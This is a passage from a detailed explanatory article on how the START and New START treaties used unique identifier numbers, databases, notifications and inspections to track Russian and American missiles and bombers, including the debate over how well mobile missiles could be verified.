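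The rule applied to both countries. Russia had the right to monitor the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, where the company assembled the Peacekeeper, but it never set up monitoring there. The right ended in April 2001, a year after the United States reported that production had stopped.

Older missiles entered the record through the baseline inspections, which started on 1 March 1995 and lasted 120 days. American teams planned to visit 65 places in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Govan compared the exercise to establishing the balance in a chequebook, after which inspectors would follow additions and subtractions and make spot checks. But the baseline for old missiles depended on what their owners had declared. If a government had hidden some SS-25s before the inspectors arrived, those missiles would have been missing from the record.

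### Checking the pair when a canister was opened

Fetter and Garwin had pointed out that one canister can hold many missiles, one after another, and the second number on newer missiles was a response to this problem.

Suppose a missile leaves Votkinsk in canister 417, and Russia declares that its first stage is number 902. For years, inspectors at its base see only 417. When the missile is retired, the crew takes it out of the canister for destruction, and inspectors may then read the number on the stage. The number should be 902, as declared. If it is not, somebody has exchanged the missile or made an error, and Russia has to explain which.

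The owner had a reason to keep accurate records even when nobody could see inside the canister. A treaty that required reductions would eventually bring many missiles to an elimination site, so the owner could not be sure that every false pairing would go unnoticed.

Still, the check came late and did not reach every missile. Older missiles had no declared first-stage number to compare. A flight test used up the stage and left only the canister. START covered part of this gap by requiring the owner to give notice when it moved these canisters, which made it harder to reuse one secretly for an undeclared missile. The inspecting side also had to give 72 hours' notice of an elimination inspection and name the site in advance, so the owner had three days to correct a stage number if it wanted to.

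### What a copied number could and could not achieve

The following is an inference from the rules. It does not rest on any recorded case of cheating.

Copying a number would not have helped a cheater bring an extra missile out of Votkinsk. The monitors would have seen the canister and could have found the duplicate by checking its number against those they had already recorded. A cheater would have needed missiles that had never passed the monitors, either from a secret factory or from a stock hidden before 1995.

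An illegal missile would have been risky to show inspectors with no number or an invented one. With a number copied from a legal missile, it could pass a single inspection, because Annex 6 gave inspectors no way to tell the two apart. A tamper-resistant tag would have exposed it the first time inspectors read the tag. The ability to detect a copied number this way was the main thing the negotiators gave up when they dropped the tags.

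To catch a copy, inspectors would have had to show that one number was in two places. Suppose there are ten bases, with a legal missile at one and its copy at another, where the copy replaces an absent missile so that the count is still correct. A team that visits two bases at random, one straight after the other, has a 1 in 45 chance of choosing that pair. If the team also knows which number belongs at which base, it needs to visit only the base with the copy, and two visits give it a 1 in 5 chance of doing so.

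Annex 6 alone did not tie numbers to bases, but START also required the owner to send a notification when it relocated a mobile launcher with its missile or moved a non-deployed missile. If inspectors saw the same number at two bases, even months apart, and had received no notification of a move between them, the owner would have had to explain it. How well the United States could check individual missiles this way depended on how much detail the notifications gave.

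An owner who wanted to cheat would have done best to keep the legal missile and an illegal duplicate with the same number at the same base, and show only one at a time. Inspectors would then always find the number at the right base and the count correct. Inspections after an exercise were one way to counter this "hot bunking", since the launchers had to return to be counted, but the owner could leave the duplicate in the forest.

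Some American officials made this argument in 2009, during the New START negotiations. *Cable 09GENEVA968* (2009), a leaked telegram published by WikiLeaks, records a debate about whether to keep the rule that mobile launchers should gather for inspection. Those who wanted to weaken or drop the rule thought gathering the legal launchers would do little to reveal a secret force that already existed, and that unique identifiers "could easily be replicated". This was one side of an internal argument about a different rule, and the telegram does not report that anybody had copied a number.

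An owner could also have used a double at an elimination site, by destroying a dummy or a worn-out missile with copied numbers on its canister and first stage and keeping the good one. Declaring the pair of numbers in advance would not have prevented this, because the owner knew both and could write them on anything. But the number would then have come off the list, and the owner could never again have shown inspectors the saved missile under its own number. The owner would have had to hide it or give it the number of another legal missile, which would have created a new double.

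## New START's numbers on every missile and bomber

New START extended START's unique identifiers from mobile ICBMs to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber on both sides, including missiles in silos and submarines. The rules for marking the weapons take up about a page. Most of the system was a shared database linked to these identifiers, and each government had to keep it up to date by sending the other standard messages.

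### The definition

The Protocol to New START defines a unique identifier (UID) as "a non-repeating alpha-numeric number" that the inspected side has applied to an ICBM, SLBM or heavy bomber. START had required the identifier to be a production number or a copy of one. New START dropped this requirement, so the owner could use the factory's serial number or a number the weapon already had for another purpose, such as an aircraft's tail number.

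Part Two of the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the other rules. Each side had to number every existing and new weapon "using its own technology". Each side decided the size of its numbers, but inspectors had to be able to read them from a spot that their escort chose, so a side that used small numbers had to let inspectors come closer. Part Two does not specify a material or require the number to be hard to copy, so stencilled paint would have been enough.

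The owner could not change a number later. Otherwise, if a number disappeared from one year's list, the other side could not have told whether the owner had destroyed the missile or renumbered it.

### Where the number went

| Weapon | Where the owner applied the number | Where the owner repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile kept in a launch canister | First stage | Canister, and the launcher once deployed |
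| Missile kept without a canister, or in separate stages | First stage | Any container for the missile, and the launcher once deployed |
| Heavy bomber | The aircraft itself | Nowhere else |

A missile's number therefore belonged to its first stage, which for American missiles counted as the missile itself. Under the treaty, a Minuteman, the American silo-based ICBM, remained the same missile if technicians replaced its upper stages, but became a different missile with a different number if they replaced its first stage.

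Under START, a canister and the stage inside it could have different numbers, but New START required the same number on both. An inspector who read the number on a canister therefore knew what number should be on the stage inside, without looking up a list of pairs. The same rule applied to transport containers. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives the example of an American SLBM in its loading tube, where the number on the first stage would be too difficult for an inspector to read.

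Once a missile was in a silo or a submarine, nobody could read the number on its first stage without taking it out. The owner therefore had to copy the number onto the launcher or, for ICBMs, somewhere near it. A road-mobile missile ready for use would have its number on the first stage, on the canister, and on or beside the vehicle. The copies spared the crew from unloading missiles for inspectors, but they showed only which missile the owner said was inside.

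The United States planned to use its bombers' tail numbers as unique identifiers. Russia could do the same, or use an aircraft's name or production number. Each side could choose where on the aircraft to put the identifier.

### Launchers had no number of their own

The definition of unique identifiers covers only missiles and bombers, though launchers are often included by mistake. A launcher displayed the number of the missile in it, so if a crew replaced the missile, the launcher had to display the new missile's number. An empty launcher had no number to display.

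The treaty form that inspectors used to choose what to examine may have encouraged the mistake. It has the words "Unique Identifier" above the spaces for both deployed and non-deployed launchers. But the same heading also includes coordinates and designations, which the two sides used to identify silos. For a deployed launcher, the identifier could only be that of the missile inside.

New START did not limit the number of stored missiles, but each had a unique identifier, so the United States could track a particular Russian missile through the database while it was in storage. It could not do this for a particular empty launcher vehicle, because empty launchers had no identifiers, although they counted toward the treaty's limit of 800.

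### Why each side used its own method

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, both sides recognised that procedures that worked well for one might be inefficient or ineffective for the other. The negotiators therefore left each side as free as possible to choose the size of its numbers and how to apply them. The two forces differed in ways that mattered for marking, such as their use of canisters.

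The two governments also designed New START's inspections and data exchanges to be cheaper than START's and less disruptive at military bases, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told senators in her *Congressional Testimony on the New START Treaty* (2010). Both delegations included former START inspectors. They tried to keep what had proved useful over 15 years, improve what had burdened their forces unnecessarily, and drop what the new limits did not require. Owner-applied numbers suited the aim of reducing cost and disruption. American bombers, for example, already had tail numbers, so using them as identifiers would have cost almost nothing.

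Both documents come from an administration that was asking the Senate to approve the treaty. These reasons mainly explain why an owner would like the arrangement, but not why the inspecting side would accept numbers that the owner could easily copy. The inspecting side most likely accepted them because the database lists where each number belongs, which makes duplicates much easier to catch.

### The database

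New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. Each side then had 45 days, until 22 March, to give the other complete data on its forces as they stood on 5 February. The data listed missiles, launchers and bombers by base and location, and included a unique identifier for each missile and bomber. Receiving the data did not commit the other side to accepting it as correct.

After that, each side had to keep the record current in several ways:

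- **Every six months**, it sent a complete new version, within 30 days of the end of the period. The first period began on 1 March 2011, so these versions described the forces at about the start of each September and March.
- **Within five days**, it reported any event that changed the data, such as a missile's arrival at a base or removal from a launcher. Changes in the number of warheads were an exception and could wait for the six-monthly version.
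- **At least 48 hours in advance**, it gave notice that a solid-fuelled missile was about to leave a factory. This gave the other side time to point its satellites at the gate.

Russia's road-mobile ICBMs were solid-fuelled, meaning that all their stages burned solid propellant. The 48-hour rule did not cover liquid-fuelled missiles, so the owner could report a new one up to five days after it entered the force.

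The two governments exchanged the messages over a secure link between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Within an hour of receiving a Russian message, the American centre translated it, telephoned the relevant agencies and sent them a cable.

Each side could also use the six-monthly lists to check the other's bookkeeping, because each new list should have matched the previous one after the reported additions and removals. Suppose a Russian base had 27 missiles in March, and Russia reported three arrivals and two departures over the next six months. The September list should then show 28 missiles. If one of those 28 had a number that was neither on the March list nor in any message since, the list would be wrong. A treaty that exchanged only totals would not have revealed this error, because the total would still be correct.

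Such a discrepancy might have been a typing error. The two countries had standard messages for asking about an unclear notification and for correcting one. A list without discrepancies showed that the owner's records were consistent. But the owner wrote both the lists and the messages, so the other country could check whether they were true only with satellites and inspectors.

As under START, the identifiers stayed secret, so outside researchers could not make this check. Each government could publish its totals, but releasing the identifiers required both sides to agree in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled questions about the treaty.

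### Which messages included the number

The Annex on Notifications, which the Defense Department has published, contains 42 standard message formats. They run from 2 to 43. There is no Format 1 because the first exchange of data happened only once and did not need a reusable form. Ten of the formats have a space for unique identifiers:

| Format | What the owner reported | Did it include the number? |
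|---|---|---|
| 2 | The complete six-monthly data | Yes, as part of the database |
| 3 | A change in the data | Yes |
| 4 | Arrival of the first prototype of a new missile type at a declared site | Yes |
| 7 | Transfer of a missile to or from another country | Yes |
| 9 | A solid-fuelled missile leaving its factory | Yes |
| 10 | An ICBM going to or from a test range abroad | Yes |
| 11 and 12 | Start and end of a bomber's visit lasting more than 24 hours | Yes |
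| 15 | A planned missile launch | No |
| 21, 22 and 23 | Intention, start and completion of a conversion or elimination | Yes |
| 24 | The year's plan for conversions and eliminations | No |

Format 7 was for the SLBMs that the United States exchanged with the United Kingdom, and Format 10 was for the Russian ICBMs sent to the Leninsk test range in Kazakhstan.

The launch notice gave a planned date and a launch area but did not identify the missile. Since a launch removed the missile from the treaty's count, the owner had to report the loss within five days, normally in Format 3. The other side learned from that report which missile the owner had used. The annual plan gave only the types and quantities of weapons that the owner intended to convert or eliminate, and their individual numbers followed in Format 21.

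### The messages about one imagined missile

Suppose a Russian factory builds a solid-fuelled, road-mobile missile and gives it the number K4172. The number and dates below are invented, but the messages follow the treaty's rules. The missile's life is short to fit within the years when Russia was sending notifications.

| Date | Event | Message from Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2012 | Russia gives notice that K4172 will leave the factory on 14 May | Format 9 |
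| 26 May 2012 | The missile arrives at its base | Format 3 |
| 8 June 2012 | The crew loads it onto a launcher | Format 3 |
| 14 March 2016 | The crew takes it off for maintenance | Format 3 |
| 20 June 2016 | The crew puts it back on a launcher | Format 3 |
| 15 January 2021 | Russia sends its elimination plan for the year | Format 24, without the number |
| 5 April 2021 | The crew takes the missile off its launcher for the last time | Format 3 |
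| 20 April 2021 | The missile arrives at an elimination site | Format 3 |
| 1 June 2021 | Russia announces that it intends to eliminate K4172 | Format 21 |
| 5 July 2021 | Work begins | Format 22 |
| 9 July 2021 | Work ends | Format 23 |

The first message might have the heading RNC/SOA 12-0451/9. RNC is Russia's code, SOA marks a message about strategic offensive arms, 12 is the year, 0451 is the message's place in that year's sequence, and 9 is the format. When the missile arrived at its base, Russia would cite this heading in its next message. The United States could then match the missile at the base with the one that had left the factory. The journey could take no more than 30 days.

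Russia would have until March 19, 2016, to report the removal for maintenance. The message would give the missile's type and number, the base and its coordinates, and the date. It would also show one fewer deployed missile and one more non-deployed missile, with the new totals. If the crew sent K4172 to a repair plant elsewhere, Russia would have to report both its departure and its arrival.

While K4172 was in the workshop, the crew could load a different missile onto the empty launcher. Russia would report that missile under its own number, and the crew would have to display that number on or near the vehicle. K4172 would keep its number when it came back into service in June, even if it went onto a different launcher.

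Russia had to announce the elimination at least 30 days before work began and report its start and completion within five days of each. Workers might burn out the propellant in the first stage and then either cut the empty case in two or make a hole in it at least a metre across. Russia then had to leave the case in the open for 60 days so that American satellites could see it, unless it was saving up several cases to display together. Inspectors could visit during the first 30 of those days.

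The workers would also have to cut the launch canister in two and leave the pieces in view for 60 days. This would prevent Russia from reusing the canister, which Fetter and Garwin had warned about, although Russia could still have painted the number on a second canister.

Russia would mention K4172 in ten of these eleven messages, and the number would then come off the list. Numbers could not repeat, so any later appearance of K4172 on a working missile would have needed an explanation.

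### "Cradle to grave"

Gottemoeller (2012), in *Hearing on New START Implementation*, compared the unique identifier to a "license plate" and said it helped with "cradle to grave" tracking. She meant that each side could follow a weapon's location and status from its arrival at an operating base, through moves, maintenance, storage and changes in deployment, until its owner converted or eliminated it.

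The record for a new solid-fuelled missile began even earlier, with the notice from the factory. Weapons that already existed in February 2011 entered the record with the number and location their owner declared in the first data exchange.

The two sides could track a weapon without always knowing where it was. While K4172 was on patrol in the forest, the database would still list it at its base, and Russia would not have to report its movements. The treaty left mobile missiles free to move because both sides thought it stabilising that an attacker could not easily find them.

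The database also simplified the locations of other weapons. It listed a submarine's missiles under the boat's home base, even while the boat was in a shipyard for overhaul, so that neither side had to let inspectors into its shipyards. A missile sent to Leninsk for a test stayed listed at the site it had left. Bombers had separate entries for where they were based and where they were located, so one aircraft could appear under two sites. If a bomber spent more than 24 hours abroad, its owner had to name only a broad region, such as Northern Europe.

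The comparison with a license plate is also imperfect because the owner of a missile under New START both issued its number and kept the official register, which a driver does not do. The other side received dated notifications about each weapon, and a satellite photograph or an inspector might contradict any of them. Russia stopped providing these notifications on 28 February 2023, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), so the United States could no longer use them to update the Russian part of the record.

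## What New START inspectors could verify with the numbers

Inspectors could compare the numbers in the database with those on the weapons during two kinds of inspection. Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. Type Two inspections covered storage sites, repair plants, test ranges, sites for destroying or converting weapons, and former treaty facilities. Each side could make ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year.

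START had allowed 28 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, considered New START's 18 inspections equivalent, because one Type One visit could check data that had required two visits under START. It also quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American military officer, as saying that New START provided "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year". His comparison is true only if each Type One visit counts as two. If each counts as one, 18 visits to 35 Russian sites come to about one per site every two years, compared with one every two and a half years for START's 28 visits to 70 sites.

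### A visit to a mobile-missile base

Suppose American inspectors want to visit a Russian base for road-mobile ICBMs. The base has several areas where the launchers park in garages, and a separate maintenance facility. Under the treaty's rules, the visit would go as follows:

1. A team of up to ten inspectors lands at one of Russia's two points of entry, where Russian escorts meet it and examine its equipment.
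2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader tells the escorts in writing which base the team will inspect.
3. Within one more hour, Russia stops certain movements at the base. No missile, first stage or mobile launcher may leave, nor may any closed container or vehicle large enough to hold one. Crews may not start taking missiles off launchers or changing their warheads.
4. An escort says how many of the base's deployed missiles are there. If fewer than half are present, the team can go ahead anyway, choose another site, or go home without using up one of its ten visits.
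5. Russia brings the team to the base within 24 hours of the choice of site. From then on, the launchers in the parking areas have to stay where they are.
6. The escort gives the team leader a set of written figures and a diagram of the site. This briefing may take no more than an hour.
7. The team leader chooses one launcher with a missile on it, and one garage that the escort has declared empty.
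8. The inspectors read the chosen missile's number, count its warheads, look into the garage and search the maintenance facility.
9. The two sides complete a written report, and each keeps a copy.

The figures in step 6 had to include the number of warheads on each deployed missile at the base, and the total. They also had to cover the missiles of each type, the launchers with and without missiles, the non-deployed missiles and first stages, and the garages. They did not have to include unique identifiers, which the inspectors' government already had from the database.

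Russia therefore had to commit to a warhead count for every missile before the team leader chose one. If 3 of a base's 27 missiles carried more warheads than Russia had declared, and all 27 were present, the inspectors would have a one-in-nine chance of choosing one of them. Once the leader had chosen, the restrictions no longer applied to the other launchers and garages. The host could break the restrictions to deal with an emergency, but the visiting team could then cancel the inspection.

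### Counting the warheads on the chosen missile

The crew could prepare the chosen missile for the warhead count where it stood, or drive it to a special building while the inspectors kept the launcher in sight. If the inspectors had lost sight of it, Russia could have substituted a missile with the right number of warheads.

The inspectors first searched the building for spare warheads. They then watched or sealed the exits while the crew uncovered the missile's front section, where the warheads sit. The crew could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Each inspector could look for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away. Afterwards the inspectors searched the building again, in case the crew had taken a warhead off the missile.

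The front section might also hold decoys or ballast. If the escort said that such an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could require proof, and the host could choose to provide it with a neutron detector. The test compared the object with the natural background. If *B* was the average of two background counts, the object passed when the average of its own two counts was no higher than

*B* + 4√*B*

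rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts, for example, the limit would be 140. The random difference between two such averages is typically about √*B*, so an object that emitted no neutrons would exceed the limit only about three times in 100,000. A higher reading did not prove that the object was a warhead, but the inspectors recorded it in their report.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* considers these counts more significant than the unique identifiers. Under START, inspectors had checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum for its type. Under New START, the United States could use the count and the identifier to record how many warheads a particular missile was carrying on the day of the visit.

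### Searching the maintenance facility

At the maintenance facility, the inspectors could read the number on every non-deployed missile. They could also measure the missiles to confirm their type and search for any that the escort had not declared. They had 24 hours for this work after the warhead count, although part of the team could start during the count. The two sides could agree to extend the time by up to eight hours.

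At ICBM bases in Russia, inspectors could look inside a container, vehicle or room only if it was big enough to hold an object about 18.9 metres long and 1.9 metres in diameter, slightly smaller than the smallest Russian ICBM. In the United States, the threshold was about 6.8 by 1.6 metres, because the first stage of an American missile counted as a missile on its own. American inspectors in Russia therefore had no right to open a ten-metre crate, even if it could have held a rocket stage.

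### Whose numbers inspectors could read

The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* gave inspectors the right to read these numbers, on weapons that were at the site when the restrictions on movement began:

| Inspection | Numbers that inspectors could read |
|---|---|
| Type One, ICBM or submarine base | The deployed missile chosen for the warhead count, and every non-deployed missile |
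| Type One, air base | The bombers chosen for inspection, normally up to three |
| Type Two, storage, repair, loading, test or training site | Every non-deployed missile, except those in silo test launchers or soft-site launchers |
| Type Two, elimination site | The eliminated solid-fuelled missiles available for inspection |
| Type Two, bomber conversion site | The converted bombers that the escort had declared |
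| Type Two, bomber storage site | Every deployed bomber |

The negotiators made an exception for missiles in test silos and soft-site launchers, which are fixed land-based launchers other than silos, because those missiles' numbers were hard to reach. The treaty describes a missile as "in" a silo but "on" a vehicle, and the exception covers only missiles "in" launchers, so it did not apply to mobile test launchers. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, this wording let American inspectors read the number on the canister of any missile on a mobile test launcher.

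Twice a year, the owner had to collect about a quarter of that year's destroyed solid-fuelled missiles at elimination sites for inspection. The other side could therefore check the numbers on at least half of the missiles destroyed each year.

Inspectors could read few of the numbers on deployed missiles. If a base had 27 missiles on launchers and three in its maintenance facility, a team could read only four of the 30 numbers. Even if all ten Type One visits in a year went to missile bases, inspectors would read the numbers of only ten deployed missiles. Reading every number once in a force of 400 deployed missiles would take at least 40 years. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* accurately describes the readings as a way to "spot check" the declared identifiers.

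At silos, inspectors could use a satellite navigation receiver as well as the missile's number. They compared the receiver's reading with the coordinates in the database to confirm that their hosts had brought them to the right silo. They could not confirm this from the number alone, because the same number can appear in two places.

Russian inspectors could also use tail numbers to check some American aircraft that no longer counted under the treaty. Once the United States had converted all its B-1B bombers to carry only non-nuclear weapons, Russia could make one visit a year to either of the two B-1B bases. The escort had to list the tail number of each converted bomber at the base and mark its parking place on a diagram, which would have made a bomber in the wrong place easy to spot. The inspectors could choose three of the bombers to examine.

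### What a matching number showed

If inspectors at a Russian maintenance facility read K4172 on a canister, and the database lists a missile with that number at the facility, the match supports Russia's claim that the declared missile is there. It also suggests that Russia keeps its records carefully, since Russia had to supply the entry before it knew which base the inspectors would choose. If the canister has the right dimensions and features, that supports the declared missile type as well.

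But a match does not prove that K4172 is on only one missile. Russia could have painted the same number on another canister at a different base. The inspectors' best chance of finding both was a sequential inspection, in which they went straight from one site to another without leaving the country. Russia had to bring them to the second site within 24 hours after they chose it. If the bases were far apart, two sightings of K4172 in such a short time would be hard to explain. However, the inspectors would find the second missile only if it was non-deployed or was the one deployed missile they happened to choose.

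A match also does not prove that the declared missile is in the canister, because the number on the outside is only a copy put there by the missile's owner. Inspectors who counted the warheads on a deployed missile saw its front section, but the original number was on the first stage, at the other end. They could compare the two numbers only when the missile was out of its canister, for example after its elimination.

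Russian inspectors had somewhat better access to American SLBMs, which the US Navy moved in containers called loading tubes. On each visit they could have an extra hatch opened on up to two tubes, and once a year they could have one missile taken out to confirm its type. The treaty's rules on searching containers gave American inspectors no similar right for missiles in Russian launch canisters.

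Inspectors also could not tell from a matching number whether Russia had missiles it never declared. They could search only within the boundaries on the site diagram, and both kinds of visit were limited to declared or formerly declared facilities. The Union of Concerned Scientists' statement that identifiers and reports of movements help inspectors make sure every delivery vehicle can be counted is therefore true for declared missiles and bombers, but not for a missile that is missing from the database and kept away from inspected sites.

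### When a number did not match

Many mismatches would have had innocent explanations. An inspector might misread a faded character, or a clerk might have made a typing error. Russia had five days to report that a missile had moved, so a missile could be at a site for days before the database showed it there. A deployed mobile missile missing from its base might be on patrol.

The inspectors could not speak directly to the base's staff, so they had to put their questions to the escort, who had to provide any information that might resolve them. If a question about an object or building remained unresolved, the inspectors could not photograph it themselves but could ask the host to do so. Both sides would then attach the picture to their copies of the report.

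If inspectors found a missile in a launcher or garage that the escort had declared empty, they could count its warheads as well as those on the missile they had already chosen, and record the result.

The inspectors' job was to record a discrepancy, and it was up to their government to decide what it meant. It could send Russia one of the standard messages asking about a notification, or raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. How serious it was would depend on the kind of mismatch:

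- If the number belonged to a missile listed at another site, Russia might have moved it and still have time to report the move. A report would settle the question only if the number was no longer at the other site.
- If the number was not in the database at all, Russia would have to explain where the missile had come from.
- If two missiles had the same number, Russia would have broken the rule that numbers must not repeat, whatever the reason.

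The public would probably not have heard about any of this, because inspectors could not disclose what they had learned unless both governments agreed, even after they stopped being inspectors.

### Seals on the bombers at Davis-Monthan

The treaty used stronger evidence than the numbers their owner had assigned for some of the old American bombers stored at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. These bombers were awaiting conversion or elimination but still counted as deployed. The United States had sealed some of them completely against dust, damp, sunlight and heat. Russia wanted to know that they held no nuclear weapons, but opening their weapons bays at every inspection would have broken the seal.

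The two governments agreed that the United States would hold a special exhibition within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, by early June 2011. Russian inspectors could choose one sealed bomber of each type and look inside its weapons bays. They could examine the others only from outside and read their tail numbers. They could then put their own unique, tamper-proof seals on the weapons bays of all the sealed bombers.

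On later Type Two visits, inspectors could read every bomber's tail number and check the seals. If a seal was damaged, they could look into that aircraft's weapons bay and apply a new one. They could also look inside up to three unsealed bombers of their choice.

Russian inspectors could read the tail number to see which aircraft the United States said it was, and check the seal to see whether anyone had opened the weapons bay since their last visit. They had applied the seals themselves, so they did not have to rely on American records for this. The seals also made it harder to substitute one aircraft for another, because the United States would have had to copy the Russian seal or move it without leaving traces, as well as paint the same tail number on a second bomber.

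An intact seal did not prove that a weapons bay had been empty when the inspectors sealed it, since they had looked inside only one aircraft of each type. This mattered little because, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, there were no nuclear weapons at Davis-Monthan and no plans to store any there.

Seals worked well for aircraft that nobody needed to open. As Fetter and Garwin had expected, they would complicate the regular maintenance that missiles in service need. At bases with active missiles, inspectors' seals were used under New START only for short periods, for example to seal the doors of a building while the crew prepared a missile there for the warhead count.

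### How the checks worked together

The Congressional Research Service describes a system that combined satellites and other national technical means with a database, notifications and inspections, so that each made up for some of the others' weaknesses.

If Russia had secretly built an extra solid-fuelled missile, it would first have risked detection when the missile left the factory. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before each legal missile left, so a satellite photo of a missile-sized canister leaving without notice would have given the United States reason to ask questions. But satellites might have missed it, and New START had no permanent monitors at the factory gate.

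If Russia then sent the extra missile to a declared repair plant, inspectors might choose that plant for their next visit. Starting an hour after they named it, nothing large enough to hold a missile could leave. They could then read the number on every non-deployed missile there, and a missing or invented number would expose the violation. To avoid this, Russia would have to give the missile a number that the database already listed at the plant.

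But that number would belong to a legal missile. Russia could not leave the legal missile at the plant, because inspectors would see two missiles with the same number. It could not send the legal missile to another declared site under its own number either, because the database would not list it there. Russia would therefore have to hide the legal missile to keep the illegal one at the plant.

The same problem would arise at a base. Russia could put the extra missile on a legal launcher and display the number of the missile it replaced, and satellite images would still show the correct launcher count. But the replaced missile would then be in storage while the database listed it on a launcher, and inspectors could detect the mismatch if they found it in the maintenance facility.

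As with "hot bunking" under START, Russia could show only one of the two missiles at a time. Each time it swapped them, it would have to move two large canisters without a satellite photographing them or inspectors arriving during the move.

If Russia kept the extra missile away from all declared sites, inspectors could never read its number, but Russia would need the kind of separate, secret support system that Fetter and Garwin had described.

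Russia could most easily evade the number checks with missiles that were on patrol. A base could have up to half of its deployed missiles away during an inspection without giving inspectors the right to choose another site, and nobody would read the numbers on the absent missiles.

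## The dispute over mobile missiles and the record to 2026

When the US Senate considered New START in 2010, critics focused on mobile missiles. Russia was building more of them, the United States had none, and the new treaty dropped most of START's special measures for them. Supporters answered that a unique identifying number on every missile, advance notice from the factories and short-notice inspections would be enough to monitor a smaller Russian force at fewer sites.

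The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The New START and the Implications for National Security* (2011) records how the debate opened on 17 June 2010. Senator John McCain said in his opening statement that he needed to be confident the treaty was verifiable and expected to know more once Congress received a new intelligence estimate. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton then testified that without the treaty there would be no verification on the ground in Russia.

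### What New START dropped

The critics' fullest list is in the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), a paper by a working group that this conservative research institute had set up to inform senators. It pointed out that New START no longer had:

- permanent monitors at the Votkinsk plant, who had made an exact count of the mobile missiles leaving it;
- suspect-site inspections to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles;
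- a limit on non-deployed mobile missiles;
- "restricted areas" of at most five square kilometres, each holding no more than ten road-mobile launchers;
- the right to ask Russia, up to seven times a year, to display launchers in the open for satellites.

The working group concluded that the treaty's verification could not detect even large-scale cheating, but it did not discuss unique identifiers. Supporters of the treaty did discuss them, and some presented them as an innovation. Thielmann (2010) wrote in *New START Verification* that they were appearing for the first time in a strategic arms agreement. That was true for silo-based missiles, SLBMs and bombers, but START had already required them on mobile missiles. New START kept the identifiers on mobile missiles, the weapons in dispute, but removed the monitors who had recorded them at the factory gate.

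### Missiles that leave a factory unannounced

The critics were right that the numbers could not replace the monitors. If Russia had meant to hide a missile, it would not have given 48 hours' notice of it or entered it in the database.

Data exchanges make it hard to slip extra missiles into the declared force as long as inspectors can check the lists, though they do nothing about missiles that stay outside that force. The working group therefore went too far when it wrote that "data exchanges do not verify anything".

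Supporters therefore had to argue that a secret force was unlikely or would not matter much. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Bush administration had already agreed to end monitoring at Votkinsk before the Obama administration took office, and Russia later rebuffed American attempts to restore it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) traces the decision to a November 2008 American proposal. It quotes Linton Brooks, who had helped negotiate START, as saying that the monitoring dated from a time when Americans feared large numbers of spare missiles and launchers, which had "proven not to be a genuine worry".

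Thielmann's figures suggest another reason why Russia might not have bothered to hide missiles. In May 2010 it deployed fewer than 600 missiles and heavy bombers, and the treaty would allow it 700, so it could have added about a hundred openly. Russia was also thought to have about 2,500 deployed warheads, against a limit of 1,550, although the difference would shrink because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. A government that wanted to cheat would have gained more by leaving extra warheads on declared missiles than by building secret missiles.

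Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, whom the Center quotes, estimated the odds of catching that kind of cheating. Suppose Russia puts too many warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles and lies about it. If each inspection picks a missile at random, the chance of at least one discovery in ten inspections is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about two in three. With 20 per cent of the missiles overloaded, it is about 90 per cent. The real odds would have been somewhat lower, because some of the ten yearly visits went to air bases and inspectors could not choose a missile that was out on patrol. The calculation also says nothing about undeclared missiles, which could never be in the sample.

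### Launchers, debris and a longer wait

Some of the working group's objections came from Russia's behaviour under START. The State Department had reported in 2005 that Russia moved some new road-mobile launchers from their factory to a "break-in" area more than 60 miles away without declaring them. The working group thought a repeat would probably go undetected under New START. Unique identifiers would not have helped, because a launcher had no identifier until it carried a missile.

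The same report found that Russia had kept SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods. To the critics, this showed that Russia could operate mobile missiles from places that looked nothing like their normal bases. The Center answered that a later State Department report, from July 2010, had found Russia in compliance with START's central limits for all 15 years. The two findings are compatible because the rules Russia broke were meant to make counting easier, and breaking them did not necessarily mean exceeding the limits.

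The working group also disliked the new rules for destroying missiles. START had let inspectors watch the last stages of the work, but under New START they saw only the debris, and only from about half of the missiles. Russia might show the same debris twice. The identifiers helped somewhat, because each first stage on display had to bear the number of a missile that Russia had said it was destroying. To reuse an old motor case, Russia would have had to renumber it, which would have been easy if the number was painted on and harder if the factory had stamped it into the case.

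Critics also complained that New START gave Russia 24 hours to bring inspectors to the site they had named, up from nine under START. The extra time mattered less than it seems, because missiles had to stay at the base from one hour after inspectors named it.

The working group also warned that Russia could call its mobile-missile bases "maintenance facilities", where inspectors had no right to count the warheads on deployed missiles. There is no sign that Russia did this in the treaty's first year. Gottemoeller told senators in 2012 that inspectors could confirm the number of warheads on any Russian ICBM or SLBM they picked at random.

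### Spare missiles without a limit

In *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, the arms control specialist Christopher Ford (2010) objected that New START did not limit stored missiles, a separate problem that better inspections would not have solved. Russia could legally own several missiles for each launcher, with as many warheads as would fit on them. A road-mobile launcher could reload after firing, and earlier negotiators had understood that this might take less than four hours.

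Each of these spares needed a number and an entry in the database. The United States would have known how many Russia declared and where it said they were, and would have had some warning if the stock grew, but it could not have objected to the stock itself.

Ford also thought the treaty might not cover launchers on trains at all, because it defined a mobile launcher as self-propelled and a railway wagon needs a locomotive. He said he hoped someone would show he had misread the text. Even on his reading, the missile on the wagon would have been an ICBM and needed a unique identifier.

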